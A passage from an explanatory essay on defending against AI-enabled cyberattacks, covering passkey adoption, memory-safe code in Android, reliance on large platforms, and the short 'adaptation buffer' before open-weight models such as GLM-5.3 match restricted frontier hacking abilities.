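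The website uses the public key to check the signature. On a fake site, the address is wrong, so the device finds no matching passkey and sends nothing, and the user has no secret to type in. This makes passkeys particularly useful against AI, which can write persuasive messages and build convincing copies of websites.

In 2016 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, had certified just over 100 products, and few platforms supported them, according to Shamas (2026). The major platforms introduced passkeys in 2022. Less than three years later, 3 billion were in use, with a 93 percent success rate for sign-ins, according to Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) puts the number in active use at 5 billion.

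One person can have many passkeys, so 5 billion passkeys does not mean 5 billion users. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75 percent had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but the survey covered only people who regularly sign in to online services. Among organisations with at least 500 employees, 68 percent were deploying or testing passkeys for staff. This figure excludes small businesses, which are often less well protected.

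Many more accounts could use passkeys than do. Cyber Security News' *15 Billion User Gain Passwordless Access to Microsoft Account Using Passkeys* reports, despite its headline, that 15 billion accounts across all services had the option by the first World Passkey Day, in 2025. Businesses also still use passwords, according to the title of Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*. If an account still accepts a password, an attacker can phish that instead. The adoption figures don't show how many thefts passkeys have prevented.

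### Memory-safe code in Android

Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can accidentally read or write memory outside the area set aside for them, or keep using memory they have already given up. Attackers can exploit these mistakes to take control of a device. Most of the flaws Anthropic has published on its dashboard are of this type. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent nearly all of these mistakes through checks when the program is built or while it runs, which amounts to a limited kind of formal verification that takes little work.

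Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. That year, by its own count, memory flaws made up 76 percent of Android's security flaws. The share fell to 35 percent in 2022, 24 percent in 2024 and below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

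Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Suppose each year's new code adds 100 memory flaws, and engineers find half of the remaining flaws every year. The number they find settles at 100 a year. If new code then stops adding flaws, engineers find 50 the next year, then 25, then about 12. Android changed more gradually, but the same principle applies. Old code becomes safer as people repair it, so most of the danger comes from new code.

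Memory safety does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. For example, one critical flaw listed on Anthropic's dashboard let attackers bypass the sign-in check of the messaging system Rocket.Chat and become administrators. Owners of old phones that no longer receive new Android versions also miss much of the benefit of memory safety.

### Why central control helped

Apple, Google and Microsoft control most of the world's phones, computers and browsers, so when they agreed to support passkeys, most people got the option without buying or installing anything. Websites had a reason to support passkeys too, because fewer users would forget passwords or lose accounts to thieves. Google needed even less cooperation to change how its own engineers wrote Android, whereas no company has similar control over air quality in the world's classrooms.

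Relying on large companies to spread defences is a problem for supporters of d/acc, who want defences that don't concentrate power. Consumers mostly choose passkeys that synchronise between devices, often through an Apple or Google account, and someone locked out of that account could lose access to many others. A company that can switch a defence on for everyone can usually switch it off too, as Meta did when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States.

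Passkeys are partly decentralized, since they follow an open standard, independent password managers can store them, and no website holds the private keys. Rust is also free for anyone to use. Large companies used their existing power to spread both technologies, but others can adopt them without those companies. This may be the most realistic way for d/acc to reach billions of people quickly, but it makes those people more dependent on the same few companies.

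### Whether attacks spread slowly too

If organisations take years to adopt new technology, attackers might too. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a 2025 essay with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, their early adoption, and later changes in how people work. Each stage takes time, so a model's test scores are a poor guide to its immediate effect on the world.

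Kapoor and Narayanan use this argument mainly to predict slow effects on jobs. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that it does not fully apply to crime, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change. They expect more delay in biology, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the general claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it is right, defenders could also adopt AI faster, though they would still have to install physical equipment.

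The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Attackers have used AI to exploit published flaws faster, which fits how they already work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that a month after the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack. A month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Attackers seem to be doing familiar things faster before they attempt new ones, as Narayanan's stages would suggest.

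### The time defenders have to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that defenders can use the time before a dangerous ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The first model with a given ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so permanently keeping that ability from criminals would require ever more intrusive controls. Toner would rather delay its spread for a limited time and use that time to work on defences, an approach close to one Bernardi and colleagues proposed earlier. Better forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do would give defenders an earlier start.

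The cost of matching older models has fallen. On hacking tasks that both models reliably solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*.

Glasswing was a direct test of Toner's idea. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access to it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities with weak safeguards about five months later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and found a slightly longer gap. Glasswing gave defenders a head start that much of the open-source world could not fully use. Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in that time, but on 8 September the ledger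 listed only 202 as fixed.

Toner had warned that the buffer might be too short or the necessary changes too hard. A buffer of five to seven months is long enough to switch on an existing feature or install a stock of purifiers, but too short for most other defences. Pfizer's vaccine trial alone took almost seven months, the number of passkeys took more than three years to reach 5 billion, and memory errors took six years to fall below a fifth of Android's flaws. Work on slow defences therefore has to begin long before a model has the dangerous ability.

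The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 will also test how quickly defences spread. If open-weight models could find the same weaknesses four to seven months after the announcement, attackers would have them between April and July 2027, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own cryptography. The delay could be longer because the companies used unreleased models. But banks, hospitals and governments may also need much longer than these companies to replace theirs.
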